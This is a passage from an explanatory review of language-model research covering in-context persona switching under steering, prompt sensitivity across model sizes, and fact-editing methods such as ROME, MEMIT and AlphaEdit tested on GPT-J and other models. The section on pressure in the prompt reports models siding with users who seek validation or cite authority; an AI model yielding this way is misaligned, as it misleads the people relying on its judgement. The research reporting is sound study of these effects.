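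The researchers averaged the probability of the persona's answer over 100 randomly drawn prompts for each combination of example count and steering strength. They then fitted the four constants a, b, γ and α to the 725 averages for each persona. To check the fit, they repeatedly set aside the results for a few neighbouring steering strengths and predicted them from the rest. The average correlation between predictions and measurements was 0.98 for Llama, 0.98 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B. For the crossover point N*, the correlations were 0.97 for Llama, 0.91 for Qwen and 0.97 for Gemma.

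A correlation of 0.98 is easier to reach here than it sounds, because the probabilities stay near 1 over a long range of prompt lengths, and any S-shaped curve would reproduce that. The researchers also held out steering strengths, not example counts, so each fit used prompts of every length. The result therefore doesn't establish that someone could observe a model with ten examples in the prompt and predict a switch at fifty.

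The averaging may also hide how sudden the changes are. Bigelow and colleagues say that the formula fits averages better than raw data. The model's behaviour might change after 20 examples with one prompt and after 50 with another, each time much more sharply than the average curve suggests.

On Llama, the log odds changed in proportion to steering strength only within a certain range, which was narrower for some personas than for others. Stronger steering moved the answers towards an even split between "yes" and "no", even with many examples in the prompt. In phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect. The researchers do not know whether that model represents the behaviour differently or whether their method of making the vector failed.

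The three main models have between seven and nine billion parameters, close to GPT-J's six billion, so abrupt changes in response to a prompt do not require a frontier model. The experiment did not include GPT-J. Unlike the three main models, GPT-J has not been instruction-tuned, so its constants could be quite different.

### The same prompt in a small and a large model

Bigelow and colleagues also ran a relabelling task with sentences from financial news. The examples in the prompt swapped the usual labels, "positive", "neutral" and "negative", so that each took on another's meaning. The formula again fitted well, with a correlation of 0.96 on held-out data. Llama-3.1-8B needed many more examples to adopt the new labels than it had needed to adopt a persona.

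Jerry Wei and colleagues tested models with 16 reversed-label examples per label, and mainly the large models switched to the reversed labels. The newer result suggests that a small model may sometimes switch too if the prompt is long enough. The tasks and models differ, so the comparison is loose, but it offers another possible explanation for some of the jumps between model sizes.

Two more invented models both have a prior of −6 and α = 1/2, but γ is 0.5 in the smaller model and 1 in the larger, so each example counts twice as much in the larger. With 64 examples in the prompt, the smaller model gives the unusual answer with a probability of 0.12 and the larger with a probability of 0.88. The smaller model would reach its midpoint at 144 examples, but a chart drawn at 64 would make it look as if only the larger model has the ability.

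Real models may differ in this way. When Bigelow and colleagues repeated the persona test on Llama-3.1-70B, the formula did as well as before (0.98), but the model began to match the personas after only a few examples, while the smaller models often needed more. This is a single comparison between sizes, and the researchers leave larger and more capable models to future work.

### Whether sensitivity to wording shrinks with size

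A model ought to respond to worked examples because they carry information about the task. Many models also respond to uninformative details, such as a typo, an extra space or a change from "Answers" to "ANSWERS". Researchers call this tendency prompt sensitivity.

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer a general explanation. Near any given prompt, they approximate the log probability of the next token as a linear function of the prompt's vector representation. For two prompts x and x′ with the same meaning, the approximation gives

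|log p(x) − log p(x′)| ≤ ‖gradient‖ × ‖x − x′‖

This bound does not account for what the prompts mean. If two prompts have vectors that are far apart, or if the gradient is large, the probabilities can differ a lot even when a reader would consider the prompts equivalent. Liu and Chu also found that the template around a question typically affected the model's raw output scores more than the question did.

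Some of the best evidence that sensitivity falls with size comes from Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*. They gave 50 open models multiple-choice questions in five templates that differed only in details such as letter case and separators. They then broke down the log odds of the correct answer into contributions from single words and combinations of words. For a pair of words, the joint contribution is

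v(both) − v(first only) − v(second only) + v(neither)

where v is the log odds when the model sees only the words in brackets and a mask hides the others. In "He is a green hand", for instance, "green" and "hand" together suggest a beginner, which neither does alone. The sensitivity score compares each sizeable contribution under two templates and divides the change by the average magnitude. It is 0 if nothing changes and 2 if every contribution changes sign.

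Within each series of models, the score fell as size increased, but even the steadiest model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, scored 1.268. A model would get that score if every contribution grew or shrank more than fourfold. Most contributions were unstable even when the model's answer stayed the same, so counting changed answers misses much of the instability inside the model.

Qin and colleagues found that a single worked example in the prompt reduced sensitivity considerably, and that further examples usually helped less. Instruction tuning also reduced it. Mixture-of-experts models were more sensitive than dense models from the same family, even with similar numbers of active parameters. Qin and colleagues suspect this is because different templates send the same question through different experts. The largest open-weight models are generally mixture-of-experts models, so the decline in sensitivity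 that Qin and colleagues measured in series of dense models may not hold for them.

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) measured lost accuracy instead. They altered the questions in six multiple-choice tests without changing the correct answers. The table gives the loss, in per cent, for the most damaging variant of each kind, averaged over the six tests.

| Model | Typos and spacing | Padding characters | Added context | Paraphrase | Average |
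|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 | 11.45 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.08 | 10.51 | 5.31 | −0.01 | 5.72 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 9.27 | 7.17 | 0.79 | 1.18 | 4.60 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 8.50 | 16.47 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 6.63 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 | 3.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 | 2.58 |
| GPT-5 | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 | 5.13 |

The average loss from prompt changes halves in Llama 3.1 between 8 and 70 billion parameters. In Qwen 3 it rises between 4 and 8 billion and then falls, almost entirely because of padding (extra spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt). Losses from typos and spacing fall only slightly with size, and GPT-5 lost about as much to them as the 8-billion-parameter Llama did. Romanou and colleagues reject the assumption that scale removes prompt sensitivity. Their results for typos support this, but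 their results for padding support it less, since the two commercial models were the least sensitive to padding. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it may lose less in ordinary use.

They also separated the variation due to wording from the variation due to difficulty. If each answer scores 1 when correct and 0 when wrong, the total variance of the scores has two parts:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question

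Variation within a question occurs when a model answers the same question correctly in one wording and incorrectly in another. In some models, it made up as much as half of the total variation. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so this share includes any randomness in how a model generates its answers and is an upper limit on the effect of wording.

Other measurements show no decline in variation across prompts as models get larger, and some show an increase. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Cao and colleagues of the Llama-2-chat family. The standard deviation of scores across prompts rose slightly, from 0.133 at 7 billion parameters to 0.156 at 70 billion, while the average score also rose. The 70-billion-parameter model scored 9.38 per cent with its worst prompt, over 45 points below its best.

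In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) found no reliable relationship between the size of small models and how much their accuracy varied with the prompt. They compared ten instruction-tuned models with 1.0 to 7.6 billion parameters and measured the gap between each model's best and worst accuracy over four prompt variants. The correlation between size and gap ranged from −0.244 to 0.474 across tests. On a film-review test, the gap was 8.4 percentage points for Phi-4-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, and 50 for Mistral-7B. With only ten models, a moderate relationship could easily have gone undetected, but differences this large between models of similar size make parameter count a poor predictor of the gap.

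### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) raise an objection similar to the one Schaeffer and colleagues raised about jumps between model sizes. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, they argue that much of the reported prompt sensitivity comes from rigid scoring, which can mark a correct answer as wrong because its form is unexpected. They tested seven models with 12 prompt templates per benchmark. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, they first used the usual scoring, which compares the probabilities of the answer options. Gemma-2-9B's accuracy ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across the templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When another language model judged whether each written answer matched the correct one, the standard deviation fell to 0.005.

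Karmakar and Chatterjee produced a similar false collapse. They asked five models to reason before answering but scored only the first character of the output, which was often the start of a word such as "Let" or "First". Average accuracy on ARC-Challenge fell from 0.80 to 0.14. When they instead searched the same outputs for the stated answer, average accuracy was 0.76.

Scoring doesn't explain all of these changes. Hua and colleagues had people check 600 answers from each of six benchmarks. For 27 per cent of the questions, the answers were correct under some of the 12 templates and wrong under others. Average accuracy can therefore stay steady while individual answers change, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. The typo losses in *Brittlebench* also point to a real effect, because the models had to answer with a letter whether or not the question contained typos.

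### Pressure in the prompt

Some changes of wording are harder to classify as either evidence or noise, such as when a user sounds certain, asks for reassurance or mentions that an authority disagrees. Huang, Fu and Ren (2026), in *SyPS*, added short lines of this kind to otherwise identical accounts of personal situations and gave the accounts to nine open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Requests for validation and expressions of distress often made the models more likely to side with the user, while an instruction to judge independently tended to make them less likely to. These shifts have a consistent direction, unlike the effects of a stray space.

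Robustness to user pressure does not improve steadily with model size. *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports that several intermediate-sized models in the Gemma-3 and Qwen-2.5 families became much less accurate when the prompt appealed to authority. Some smaller models were about as accurate under this pressure as without it, and some larger models were less affected than the intermediate ones.

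*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tests models that score recorded attempts at a task from images and text. It counts how often paraphrasing the instructions moves a score across the boundary between failure and success. Within two model families, this tended to happen more often with larger models.

### Why the measurements disagree

The shape of the sigmoid may be one reason for the conflicting trends. Suppose a change in wording adds one unit to the log odds of the correct answer. A probability of 0.50 would rise to 0.73, but 0.98 would rise only to 0.99, and 0.02 only to 0.05. The same shift in log odds changes the probability most near the midpoint of the curve. A larger model may therefore look more sensitive on a hard task, where its probability has risen from near zero to the middle of the curve, and steadier on an easy task, where its probability has moved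 past the middle. Measured sensitivity could then rise and fall with model size even if wording affected every model's log odds equally.

An early test by EleutherAI fits the rising part of this pattern. EleutherAI tried a range of few-shot prompts for classifying film reviews on several small GPT-3 and GPT-Neo models. The weakest model, GPT-3's ada, averaged 51.9 per cent accuracy, with a standard deviation across prompts of 3.7 points. The best, babbage, averaged 69.4 per cent, with a standard deviation of 8.4 points. Accuracy did not rise steadily with size in either family.

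In the same test, how well a prompt worked on one model had almost no correlation with how well it worked on another, even though the researchers had expected models trained on similar data to do best with similar prompts. In a related result on much newer models, Romanou and colleagues found that a single kind of alteration changed the models' ranking in 63 per cent of cases. A researcher who chooses a prompt because it works well on a small model may therefore give a larger model an unusually bad prompt and mistake the result for an effect of size.

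## How facts are edited in GPT-J

Editing GPT-J's weights to change its answer about the Eiffel Tower requires deciding which weights to alter and by how much. Meng and colleagues used an experiment they call causal tracing to decide where to edit, and derived a formula for the change.

### Causal tracing

Causal tracing is a way to find the internal states that matter most when a model recalls a fact. It runs the model three times on the same prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle".

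1. In the clean run, the researcher gives the model the prompt and records the vector at every token and every layer.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before they enter the first layer. The noise has three times the standard deviation of the model's token vectors, so the model loses much of the information about the subject and "Seattle" becomes less likely.
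3. In the restored run, the researcher adds the noise again but replaces the vector at one token and one layer with its clean version. The later layers then run as usual.

If "Seattle" becomes likely again, the restored vector carried information that the model needed. The size of the recovery is the indirect effect of that vector:

indirect effect = P(Seattle, with noise and one clean vector) − P(Seattle, with noise)

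Meng and colleagues ran this test on 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, already knew. The noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0 to 8.5 per cent. Restoring a single vector at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 percentage points, nearly half of the loss. This effect was a new finding, whereas they had expected strong effects at the end of the prompt, just before the prediction.

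They then restored only the output of the feedforward blocks, or only that of the attention blocks. Restoring one block made almost no difference, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last subject token, restoring feedforward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs up to 1.6. They also tried holding the feedforward outputs at that token to their corrupted values. Restoring a vector in the lowest layers then stopped helping, while restoring one in the higher layers worked almost as well as before. The information therefore seemed to enter through the feedforward blocks in between.

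These are averages, and individual facts can differ from them. For example, the model's prediction of where Mitsubishi Electric has its headquarters depended on the word "Mitsubishi" and hardly at all on "Electric", the last token of the name.

### A feedforward layer as a store of keys and values

Meng and colleagues explain the traces by treating a feedforward block as a key-value store. The block's first matrix and a nonlinear function turn the incoming vector into a key k. The second matrix, W, turns the key into a value v = Wk, which the layer adds to the token's vector. At the last token of "Eiffel Tower", the key would identify the subject, and the value would carry information the model associates with it, such as Paris. Attention blocks in later layers would then copy this information to the end of the prompt.

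The whole matrix W processes every key, so no entry is used for only one fact. Adding a fact requires changing the output for one key while changing the outputs for all other keys as little as possible.

### Deriving the ROME update

Let the columns of K be the keys already in use, and the columns of V the matching values. Meng and colleagues assume that training has made W the best linear fit between the two, so that it minimises ‖WK − V‖². At the minimum,

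W K Kᵀ = V Kᵀ

An edit adds one requirement. The new matrix Ŵ must send the key k* to the value v* exactly, and must otherwise keep the same squared error as small as it can. With a vector of Lagrange multipliers Λ, the condition for the minimum becomes

Ŵ K Kᵀ = V Kᵀ + Λk*ᵀ

Subtracting the first equation from the second and writing C for KKᵀ gives

(Ŵ − W) C = Λk*ᵀ

Since C is symmetric, multiplying both sides by its inverse gives the update:

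Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

The requirement Ŵk* = v* then determines Λ:

Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

| Symbol | Meaning | Size in GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| W, Ŵ | The block's second matrix before and after the edit | 4,096 × 16,384 |
| k* | The key for the edited subject | 16,384 |
| v* | The value that leads the model to the new answer | 4,096 |
| C | A summary of existing keys, showing which directions they use most | 16,384 × 16,384 |
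| Λ | The gap between the wanted and the current value, divided by a single number | 4,096 |

The matrix that ROME adds to W is a column multiplied by a row, so its rows are all multiples of a single row. Such a matrix has rank one, hence the name Rank-One Model Editing.

Nobody can list all the keys a model uses, so Meng and colleagues estimated C from 100,000 keys that they recorded while running the model on Wikipedia text. They needed to estimate C only up to a constant factor, because scaling C doesn't change the update.

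The key k* is the average of the keys at the last token of the subject's name, taken over about 20 prompts that each put a different short random text before the name. Gradient descent then finds v*, a vector that makes the model predict "Rome" when it replaces the block's output at that token. A penalty keeps the model's continuation of "Eiffel Tower is a" close to what it was before, so that the model still describes it as a tower. The weights change only after this search, when the formula is applied at layer 5 of GPT-J, counting from zero.

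### How side effects arise

The formula also gives the change in output for any other key k:

Ŵk − Wk = (v* − Wk*) × [(C⁻¹k*)ᵀk / (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*]

The term in square brackets is the share of the edit that spills over to k. It equals 1 for the edited key itself.

In an invented two-dimensional case, let W and C both be the identity matrix, with k* = (1, 0) and v* = (0, 2). The current output for k* is (1, 0), so the gap is (−1, 2). The divisor is 1, so Λ = (−1, 2), and the new matrix has the rows (0, 0) and (2, 1). It sends k* to (0, 2). The key (0, 1) is orthogonal to k*, so its output stays at (0, 1). But the output for the similar key (0.8, 0.6) changes from (0.8, 0.6) to (0, 2.2), because 80 per cent of the edit is added to it.

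C can reduce this damage. Suppose the store holds nine more copies of the key (0.8, 0.6), which add nine times that key's product with itself to C. The last column shows the results of the same edit with this new C.

| Key | Output before | After, with C the identity | After, with nine more keys at (0.8, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited key | (1, 0) | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| (0.8, 0.6) | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 2.2) | (0.61, 0.98) |
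| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1.02, −1.04) |

Only 19 per cent of the edit now reaches the common key, but the output for the rarer key (0, 1) changes a great deal. ROME limits changes to the outputs for keys that are common in the sample text, partly by allowing larger changes for rare ones.

Real keys have thousands of dimensions, which leaves more room to avoid such conflicts. Still, the Louvre's key is probably closer to the Eiffel Tower's than a random subject's is. Meng and colleagues used neighbours like the Louvre in CounterFact's specificity test because they expected these subjects to have internal vectors similar to the edited subject's, and so to be affected most by an edit.

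### MEMIT: many facts over several layers

ROME inserts one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) tested it on GPT-J in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* and found that its performance under repeated edits had already begun to decline at 32 edits. Their own method, MEMIT, stores thousands of facts at once.

It drops the requirement that a new key must give exactly the new value. Instead it minimises the total squared error on old and new pairs together. Let K₁ and V₁ hold the new keys and values, let R = V₁ − WK₁ be the gaps, and let C₀ stand for the old keys. The same algebra as before gives the change to W:

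Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

C₀ is λ times the average of kkᵀ over keys from sample text. Its size matters here because λ determines how much weight the old associations get relative to the new ones. In the two-dimensional case, with C₀ equal to λ times the identity, a single edit closes 1/(1 + λ) of the gap to the target output. The output for (1, 0) would move only to (0.5, 1) with λ = 1, but to (0.09, 1.82) with λ = 0.1. On GPT-J, raising λ improved specificity but lowered efficacy and generalisation, and the combined score peaked at a λ of around 10,000.

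MEMIT also spreads each change over several layers, since smaller changes to each matrix tend to do less harm. To choose the layers, Meng and colleagues traced 501 facts in GPT-J and selected layers 3 to 8, where feedforward blocks made the most difference. For each new fact, they first search for a vector that would produce the new answer if it replaced the model's own vector at layer 8, at the last subject token. They then update the layers in order, starting with layer 3, whose update is meant to close a sixth of the gap between the current vector and the wanted one. Because that update alters everything above it, they run the model again before updating layer 4 to close a fifth of the remaining gap. They continue in this way up to layer 8, whose update is meant to close the rest of the gap. If every update worked exactly as intended, all six layers would contribute equally.

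They tested MEMIT with 10,000 CounterFact edits on GPT-J and on GPT-NeoX-20B, the largest model they edited.

| Model and method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity | Combined (harmonic mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, unedited | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 | 22.4 |
| GPT-J, finetuned | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 | 67.6 |
| GPT-J, ROME one fact at a time | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 | 50.3 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 85.8 |
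| GPT-NeoX-20B, unedited | 16.8 | 18.3 | 81.6 | 23.7 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B, MEMIT | 97.2 | 82.2 | 70.8 | 82.0 |

In 2022 this was good evidence that the method could work in models larger than GPT-J. Generalisation was about six points lower in the larger model, a bigger difference than the reported margins of error. But the two runs also used different settings, so the comparison doesn't show that size caused the drop.

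ROME was still the better choice for editing a handful of facts. Its edits held up better when prompts were reworded, though they were slightly less specific. Meng and colleagues attribute this to the fact that ROME requires the new value to be matched exactly.

### AlphaEdit: changes that avoid stored keys

When MEMIT makes edits one after another, the damage to other facts accumulates. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that specificity declines continuously on GPT-J. In *AlphaEdit*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) try to prevent this by restricting the directions in which W may change.

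They collect keys from 100,000 facts in Wikipedia as the columns of a matrix K₀ and compute the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ. An eigenvector with an eigenvalue of zero is a direction that none of these keys uses. Collecting such eigenvectors in a matrix U gives the projection P = UUᵀ, which removes every component along a direction in use. For any change Δ,

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

so the outputs for all the collected keys stay exactly as they were. AlphaEdit then looks for the change of this restricted kind that best fits the new facts, with one penalty on its size and another on disturbing earlier edits. If Kₚ holds the keys of those earlier edits, the solution is

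ΔP = RK₁ᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

This formula differs from MEMIT's mainly in using the projection P instead of the term for old keys. P does not depend on the new facts, so it needs to be computed only once per matrix.

In the two-dimensional case, fully protecting the key (0.8, 0.6) restricts the update to the direction (0.6, −0.8). A full-strength edit along that direction still sends (1, 0) to (0, 2) without changing the output for the protected key. But protection is guaranteed only for keys in the sample, and the edit moves the output for the unprotected key (0, 1) to (1.33, −1.67).

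Even for those keys, the protection is approximate in practice. Eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero, so Fang and colleagues count any direction with an eigenvalue of up to 0.01 as unused. They tested the method on GPT-J with 2,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100. Specificity was 75.5 per cent, compared with 63.6 for MEMIT and 83.1 for the unedited model. Efficacy and generalisation were each about a point higher than MEMIT's. The projection helped, but specificity still fell by almost eight points from the unedited model, so many neighbouring facts were not fully protected.

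Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, obtained nearly the same scores on GPT-J, with a specificity of 75.7 per cent. When they continued to 10,000 edits, performance was stable up to 3,000, the most the original tests had covered, and worsened after about 5,000.

### What must be set again for another model

The formulas do not include the model's parameter count and apply to any matrix of the right kind, but almost all their inputs have to come from the particular model. The table shows MEMIT's settings for the two models in the original paper and for a LLaMA model, as reported in *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024).

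| Setting | GPT-J | GPT-NeoX-20B | LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers edited | 3–8 | 6–10 | 5–10 |
| λ, the weight on old associations | 15,000 | 20,000 | 4,000 |
| Sampled keys for the covariance statistics | 100,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Limit on the change to a vector, relative to its length | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.90 |

The settings do not vary with model size in any simple way. Researchers also choose them differently. For example, *CounterMoral* (2026), a study of editing moral judgements, skipped causal tracing and used ROME at the default layer of an editing library.

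The covariance statistics cannot carry over from one model to another, because the two models' keys are different vectors, often of different lengths. The statistics also take more memory and computation in larger models. Doubling the length of a key quadruples the number of entries in C, and the editor must also invert a matrix of that size.

Architecture can matter as much as size. Microsoft's Phi-3, for example, combines two feedforward matrices that other models keep separate. Suresh and Hariharan found that AlphaEdit's advantage was uneven across newer model families, and they attribute this to the editing method's assumptions about architectural details like this one. The new models they tested had at most 3.8 billion parameters, fewer than GPT-J.

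How far an edit spills over to other facts depends on how similar their keys are, which is a result of training, not a setting. A larger model has longer keys, which could make the keys for the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre less similar, but it may also store many more facts about each. The algebra doesn't determine which effect is stronger, so this has to be measured on the larger model.

### Causal traces in models of different sizes

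Even well-chosen settings might not help if larger models recalled facts differently. Meng and colleagues therefore repeated their causal traces on models ranging from GPT-2 Medium, with 334 million parameters, to GPT-NeoX-20B, about 60 times as large.

In every model, restoring vectors at the last token of the subject had a strong effect, feedforward blocks accounted for much of that effect, and attention dominated at the end of the prompt. The layers with the largest effects differed between models. In GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B, attention in the first few layers also mattered more at the last subject token than it did in GPT-2. Meng and colleagues suggest that attention may play a larger part in storing facts in these models. Alternatively, the models may have to process the subject's name more quickly because they have fewer layers (28 and 44, against 48 in GPT-2 XL). In GPT-NeoX-20B, restoring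 a vector before the last subject token could make the right answer less likely.

The results of single ROME edits changed little with model size. The combined score was 87.4 for GPT-2 Medium, 88.2 for GPT-2 Large, 89.2 for GPT-2 XL and 91.5 for GPT-J. Part of this rise occurred because the larger models got more of the neighbouring facts right before any edit.

Meng and colleagues say that the similar traces help explain why ROME still works in larger models. Their evidence covers only models with up to 20 billion parameters, all from two families of similar design released between 2019 and 2022.

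### Where a fact is and where to edit it

That explanation assumes that tracing finds the right place to edit. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this assumption on GPT-J, one fact at a time. They had noticed that, for many facts, ROME and MEMIT edits worked even though the traces peaked well outside the layers those methods edit.

They took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completed correctly and traced each one. Then they edited each fact with ROME at nine different layers. They measured success by how much of the possible gain in probability the false answer achieved:

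rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

Hase and colleagues found that tracing was a poor guide to which layer to edit, because facts with a strong tracing effect at a layer were generally no easier to change there. The correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13 at ROME's usual layer and close to zero at most others. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 per cent.

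Much of the 94.7 per cent probably reflects failure at the last layer, because ROME's average score was above 96 per cent at every other layer tested. With nearly every edit succeeding at those layers, there was also little variation left for tracing to predict. Success on reworded prompts varied much more, but tracing results added only 2.4 percentage points to the prediction of it. For 74 facts whose traces were concentrated in a few layers, they added 0.2 points to the prediction of rewrite scores.

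Hase and colleagues also tried tasks closer to causal tracing, such as erasing a fact or making the model give the right answer despite noise in the subject. Across these tasks and four editing methods, tracing explained at most an additional 3.2 per cent of the variation in rewrite scores.

Average traces can still help identify a reasonable range of layers to edit. In the MEMIT experiments, edits to late layers with weak average effects did considerably worse than edits to the layers identified by tracing. Hase and colleagues also found that editing early to middle layers worked best on the usual measures. But editing later layers did less damage to what the model wrote about the subject in general, so the best layer depends partly on what one wants to preserve.

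Part of the original account still holds. Tracing highlighted the last token of the subject, and separate editing tests confirmed that this is a good place to intervene and that feedforward blocks are better targets than attention. But the finding undermines the inference that a successful edit shows where a fact is stored. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that the model gathers at others. In that case, many layers could store a given fact, though only some do.

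Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact. As evidence, they cited a 2021 study of the language model BERT by Sumu Zhao and others, which they read as showing that layers can be swapped with little effect. Hase and colleagues read the same study as showing that arbitrary swaps do great damage, and say that their own hypothesis would therefore be surprising. Neither group establishes why ROME works at so many layers.

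This makes it harder to apply GPT-J's success to larger models. If ROME worked because tracing had found where facts are stored, a similar trace in a larger model would be a good reason to expect similar edits to work there. Without that link, the editor has to try several layers and measure the results. Hase and colleagues also caution that their own finding may not generalise to models larger than GPT-J, because such models show phase changes in their behaviour under prompting.

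## How prompts expose failed edits

An edit to GPT-J can pass the usual tests of efficacy, generalisation and specificity but still fail on prompts those tests leave out. In *But is it really in Rome* (2022), Thibodeau tried some of these prompts on GPT-2 and GPT-J after ROME edits.

### Prompts that do not name the subject

Thibodeau edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, then asked it how to get to the tower, and the model gave directions past the Colosseum. But when asked for the name of the famous tower in Rome, the model answered "Colosseum". When asked for the famous tower in Paris, it still named the Eiffel Tower, and in one case added that it was in Rome. Thibodeau reversed the subject and object of many other edits and always got the same kind of result.

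Edits also failed when the model had to work out who the subject was. Thibodeau changed the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English. The model gave English when the prompt contained her name, but French when the prompt described her as the lead actress of one of her films. After an edit that made Jeff Bezos a native French speaker, the model gave French for every prompt with his name, but Spanish for "the founder of Amazon", which was neither the old answer nor the new one.

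These failures are unsurprising because ROME ties the new value to a key at the last token of the subject's name. If the name isn't in the prompt, the model may never compute that key at the edited layer, in which case the edit has little effect.

An edit can still change a model's answers about other words whose keys are similar. When Thibodeau changed a model's answer about what cheese comes from, the answer for the French word "fromage" stayed the same, but the answers for "cheddar", "feta" and "gouda" sometimes changed. A person who learned something new about cheese would apply it to "fromage" before feta.

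Thibodeau guessed that larger models might have clearer, more human-like concepts, so that a simple method could edit a whole concept at once. Thibodeau's opposite guess was that they might separate similar tokens more, so that an edit to one word would affect related words even less. This would help specificity, because the model would still place the Louvre in Paris, but edits would be less likely to affect prompts where the subject must be inferred. The post does not test either guess, and Thibodeau warns that the results for related words depend heavily on the prompt and the edit.

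### The edited statement in front of another question

Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, studied the opposite problem, in which an edit changes answers it should not affect. They used ROME to edit GPT-2 medium so that it placed the Louvre in Rome. When the prompt mentioned the Louvre, the edited model completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome". They call such edits "loud facts".

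The ordinary specificity test misses this because its prompts do not mention the edited subject. In their benchmark, CounterFact+, Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues put the edited statement before each CounterFact question about a neighbouring subject. For example, a prompt about Montesquieu's native language begins with the statement that Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is English, but the correct answer for Montesquieu is still French.

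They use three measures. As before, o^c is the correct answer, o* is the new answer from the edit, and P and P* are the model's probabilities before and after the edit.

- The neighbourhood score is the usual specificity score, the share of prompts for which P*(o^c) > P*(o*).
- The neighbourhood magnitude is the average of P*(o^c) − P*(o*), so it also records how far apart the two answers are.
- The neighbourhood KL divergence compares the model's whole next-token distribution before and after the edit. For each prompt it is the sum over all tokens w of P(w) log [P(w) / P*(w)], which is zero if nothing has changed.

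The third measure can detect changes that the other two miss. Suppose an unedited model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.40, "Rome" 0.01 and "Vatican" 0.01. An edit raises "Vatican" to 0.31 and leaves "Paris" and "Rome" unchanged. The score and the magnitude stay the same, but the divergence rises from 0 to about 0.39.

The table gives the neighbourhood scores on both versions of the test. The last column is each edited model's score on CounterFact+ divided by the unedited model's, calculated from the published figures.

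| Model | Method | CounterFact | CounterFact+ | Share of unedited score kept on CounterFact+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium (355 million) | Unedited | 0.75 | 0.46 | – |
| | Finetuning with a limit | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.46 |
| | ROME | 0.72 | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) | Unedited | 0.78 | 0.52 | – |
| | Finetuning with a limit | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| | ROME | 0.76 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| | MEMIT | 0.77 | 0.32 | 0.62 |
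| GPT-J (6 billion) | Unedited | 0.83 | 0.63 | – |
| | Finetuning with a limit | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.86 |
| | ROME | 0.79 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| | MEMIT | 0.82 | 0.40 | 0.63 |

On the ordinary test, ROME keeps at least 95 per cent of the unedited score at every size. With the extra sentence, it keeps between a quarter and a half. The sentence also misleads unedited models, perhaps because they favour words that appeared recently in the prompt, but it misleads models edited with ROME or MEMIT much more.

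Finetuning with a limit on how far the weights move performs best on CounterFact+, but its edits fail more often on reworded prompts, and weak edits have fewer side effects.

### What three model sizes can show

Raw scores improve with model size for every method, but so do the scores of the unedited models. Dividing by the unedited score is one way to correct for this. ROME's corrected score improves from 0.24 to 0.27 to 0.52, while MEMIT's hardly changes between GPT-2 XL and GPT-J.

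The results are less encouraging when the scores are subtracted. ROME lowers the score by 0.35 in GPT-2 medium, 0.38 in GPT-2 XL and 0.30 in GPT-J. MEMIT lowers it by 0.20 in GPT-2 XL and 0.23 in GPT-J, so by this calculation it does slightly worse in the larger model. Only finetuning improves steadily with model size under both calculations.

The other two measures don't show a steady trend for ROME either. Its neighbourhood magnitude on CounterFact+ was −0.32 in GPT-2 medium, −0.38 in GPT-2 XL and −0.12 in GPT-J. The divergence also rose before it fell, from 2.5 to 3.3 to 1.8, in units of 10^−5. (These values are too small to be sums over the whole vocabulary, given how far the magnitudes moved. They are probably averages, which would not affect the comparison, since the three models have vocabularies of almost the same size.)

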